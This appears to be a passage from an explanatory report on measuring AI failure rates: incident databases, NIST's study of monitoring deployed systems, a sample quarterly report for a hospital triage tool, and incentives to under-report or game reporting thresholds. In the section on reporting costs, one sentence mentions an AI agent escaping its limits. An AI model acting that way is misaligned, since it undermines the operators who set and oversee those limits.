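Suppose the number of reports about AI agents doubles in a year. If people used agents three times as much and reported the same share of failures, the failure rate fell by a third. If use stayed the same but journalists took more interest, the rate might not have changed. These cases look the same in the database because it records only the number of reports.

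Pan and colleagues mention a Deloitte Australia report with invented references and an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about fares. Cases like these show how failures happen, which helps other operators design tests and safeguards. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident descriptions to classify causes but not to estimate failure rates. They take the same view of a new registry of AI agent incidents, which they consider useful for finding similar cases.

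Developers' announcements may report exposure to a fault without counting the resulting failures, as Anthropic's 2025 account of its server faults did.

Records of what agents do could be much better, because software already logs most of it. Pan and colleagues suggest defining the event in advance, such as an unsafe tool call, and recording it alongside the number of task-hours or tool calls. The log should also include the version, tools and permissions in force, so that an operator can check whether a repair reduced the rate of the event.

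### Obstacles to better monitoring

NIST's *New Report* summarises AI 800-4, the American standards agency's March 2026 study of monitoring deployed AI systems. The agency held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the literature. It sorted monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether a system works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and wider effects on society.

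Several of the obstacles it lists bear directly on failure reporting:

- Performance degradation and drift are hard to detect.
- Logs are scattered across different parts of a system.
- Monitoring that relies on people can't easily keep up with rapid releases.
- Companies lack trusted standards for monitoring methods.
- Arrangements for sharing information are immature.
- Competitive pressure works against careful oversight.

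Scattered logs make failure rates especially hard to calculate. The vendor of a triage tool knows which version produced each answer, and the hospital knows what happened to the patient. Neither can calculate a failure rate for each version without the other's records.

The study also leaves open how often to monitor, whether the effort should depend on the level of risk, and how to avoid burdening customers. It is a collection of expert views, so it doesn't show how common or costly each obstacle is.

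### A one-page report

A useful report should let a reader calculate the failure rate, see how severe the failures were, and judge whether anything has changed. The form below does this for the earlier example of a system with 10,000 cases in each of two periods. We assume the system is a triage tool and each period is one quarter. The failure counts come from the earlier example, but the details about versions, inputs, delays and missing outcomes are additional assumptions.

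| Item | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.3 | 2.3 for 6,500 cases, then 2.4 for 3,500 |
| Operating envelope | Adults at three emergency departments, with records entered by nurses | Same |
| Failure definition | Mild (loss 1): wrong level, no lasting harm. Serious (10): delay that leads to a longer hospital stay. Catastrophic (100): delay that causes death or permanent injury | Same |
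| Exposure | 10,100 cases, 10,000 with a known outcome | 10,200 cases, 10,000 with a known outcome |
| Mild failures, with 95% interval | 80 (63–99) | 75 (59–94) |
| Serious failures, with 95% interval | 15 (8–25) | 15 (8–25) |
| Catastrophic failures, with 95% interval | 5 (2–12) | 10 (5–18) |
| CVaR at 99.9% | 55, from 10 cases (5 catastrophic) | 100, from 10 cases (all catastrophic) |
| Change in inputs | None found | Rare inputs rose from 1% to 2% of cases |
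| Detection delay | No alarm | Input alarm after 14 days, no alarm from outcomes |
| Missing outcomes | 100 cases | 200 cases |
| Changes since last report | None | Version 2.4 added; no late changes to last quarter's counts |

The failure rate is 1% in both quarters, even though catastrophic failures doubled. The doubling could be chance, but the hospital should investigate now because more patients could die while it waits for certainty.

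The change in inputs may explain the additional failures. Suppose all the catastrophic failures in the log involved rare inputs, with 5 among 100 such cases last quarter and 10 among 200 this quarter. The failure rate on rare inputs was then 5% in both quarters, so the tool is as bad at rare cases as it was before, and the hospital simply has more of them. Sending those cases straight to a nurse would be a better remedy than going back to version 2.3. If 4 of this quarter's 10 catastrophic failures happened under version 2.4, its rate would be 11 per 10,000 cases, compared with 9 for version 2.3, but both rates are based on too few failures to show whether version 2.4 is worse.

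A report should give failure counts alongside CVaR. CVaR is now 100, the maximum on this scale, because every case in its tail is catastrophic. It would still be 100 if catastrophic failures doubled again to 20. At the lower end of the interval for catastrophic failures, it would be about 53, close to last quarter's figure.

Missing outcomes could matter more than everything else in the report. If all 200 unknown cases were catastrophic, the total would be 210 instead of 10. That is very unlikely, but the report doesn't rule it out. Staff could greatly reduce this uncertainty by spending a few days tracing a random 60 of the 200 patients by telephone. If they found no catastrophic failures, they could be 95% confident that the remaining cases included at most about eight.

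The entry for detection delay should also state the smallest rise in failures that the monitor can detect. Otherwise a reader could take "no alarm" to mean that catastrophic failures haven't increased, although this monitor can't detect a doubling of them.

A single hospital may have too few cases for a useful report. If it has 500 cases in a quarter and no catastrophic failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 60 per 10,000 on the failure rate. If 20 similar hospitals pooled their records and still found no catastrophic failures, the limit would be 3 per 10,000. The vendor is usually best placed to collect these records, as long as each hospital can check its own.

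The form shows how a system's performance compares with its own past. To compare two vendors' systems, a buyer also needs data from similar patients and the same method of finding failures. Lin and colleagues propose writing an "evaluation contract" before anyone interprets the data. It specifies the capability, the outcome, the exposure, the conditions of use, how the data are produced and what is being compared.

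### What reporting costs

Exposure figures can reveal how many customers a company has and how fast it is growing. As a compromise, the company could give the regulator the exact number and publish a range. Ten catastrophic failures in 5,000 to 15,000 cases, for example, is a rate of about 7 to 20 per 10,000. That range is about as wide as the sampling interval, so the public loses some precision but still learns roughly how large the risk is. Other details need more protection. A count of one death at a small hospital could identify the patient, and a full description of how an agent escaped its limits could help someone repeat the attack.

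California exempts its incident reports from public-records requests, which may make companies more candid with the state. But the exemption also prevents hospitals and businesses from using the reports to choose a model, and a yearly summary without company names won't help them compare vendors.

The incentive to under-report is harder to deal with. Suppose two vendors have equal exposure. Vendor A has 20 severe failures and finds 18, while vendor B has 30 and finds 12. B would report a third fewer failures than A despite having 50% more. Penalties based on reported failures would therefore reward B for not looking. A regulator could correct this by having an independent reviewer check a random sample of each vendor's cases to estimate the share of failures the vendor misses. The regulator could then penalise poor detection instead of honest counts.

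Automated driving has the reverse problem. IIHS estimates that around half of all human crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, while companies report nearly every qualifying crash because breaking the federal rules is risky for their business. Directly comparing reported crash rates would therefore make automated vehicles look worse relative to human drivers than they are.

Any threshold for reporting gives people a reason to stay just below it. If a rule covers damage above $1,000, an operator could value a repair at $950. If a vendor must issue a public warning after ten catastrophic failures in a quarter, it could sell the same model under two names and report five failures for each. Regulators can make this harder by counting all uses of the same model together and by asking for the number of events just below the threshold, where a sudden cluster would be a reason to audit.

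Reporting thresholds can distort crash counts even when nobody games them. Automated cars carry expensive sensors, so a minor bump can exceed a damage threshold that the same bump to an ordinary car would not. NHTSA also changed its reporting threshold in 2025, and fewer minor crashes now qualify. A fall in reported crashes after that date could be due to the rule change rather than better driving. Analysts can avoid this problem by using an outcome that the change didn't affect, such as airbag deployment, or by applying the new threshold to the old reports.
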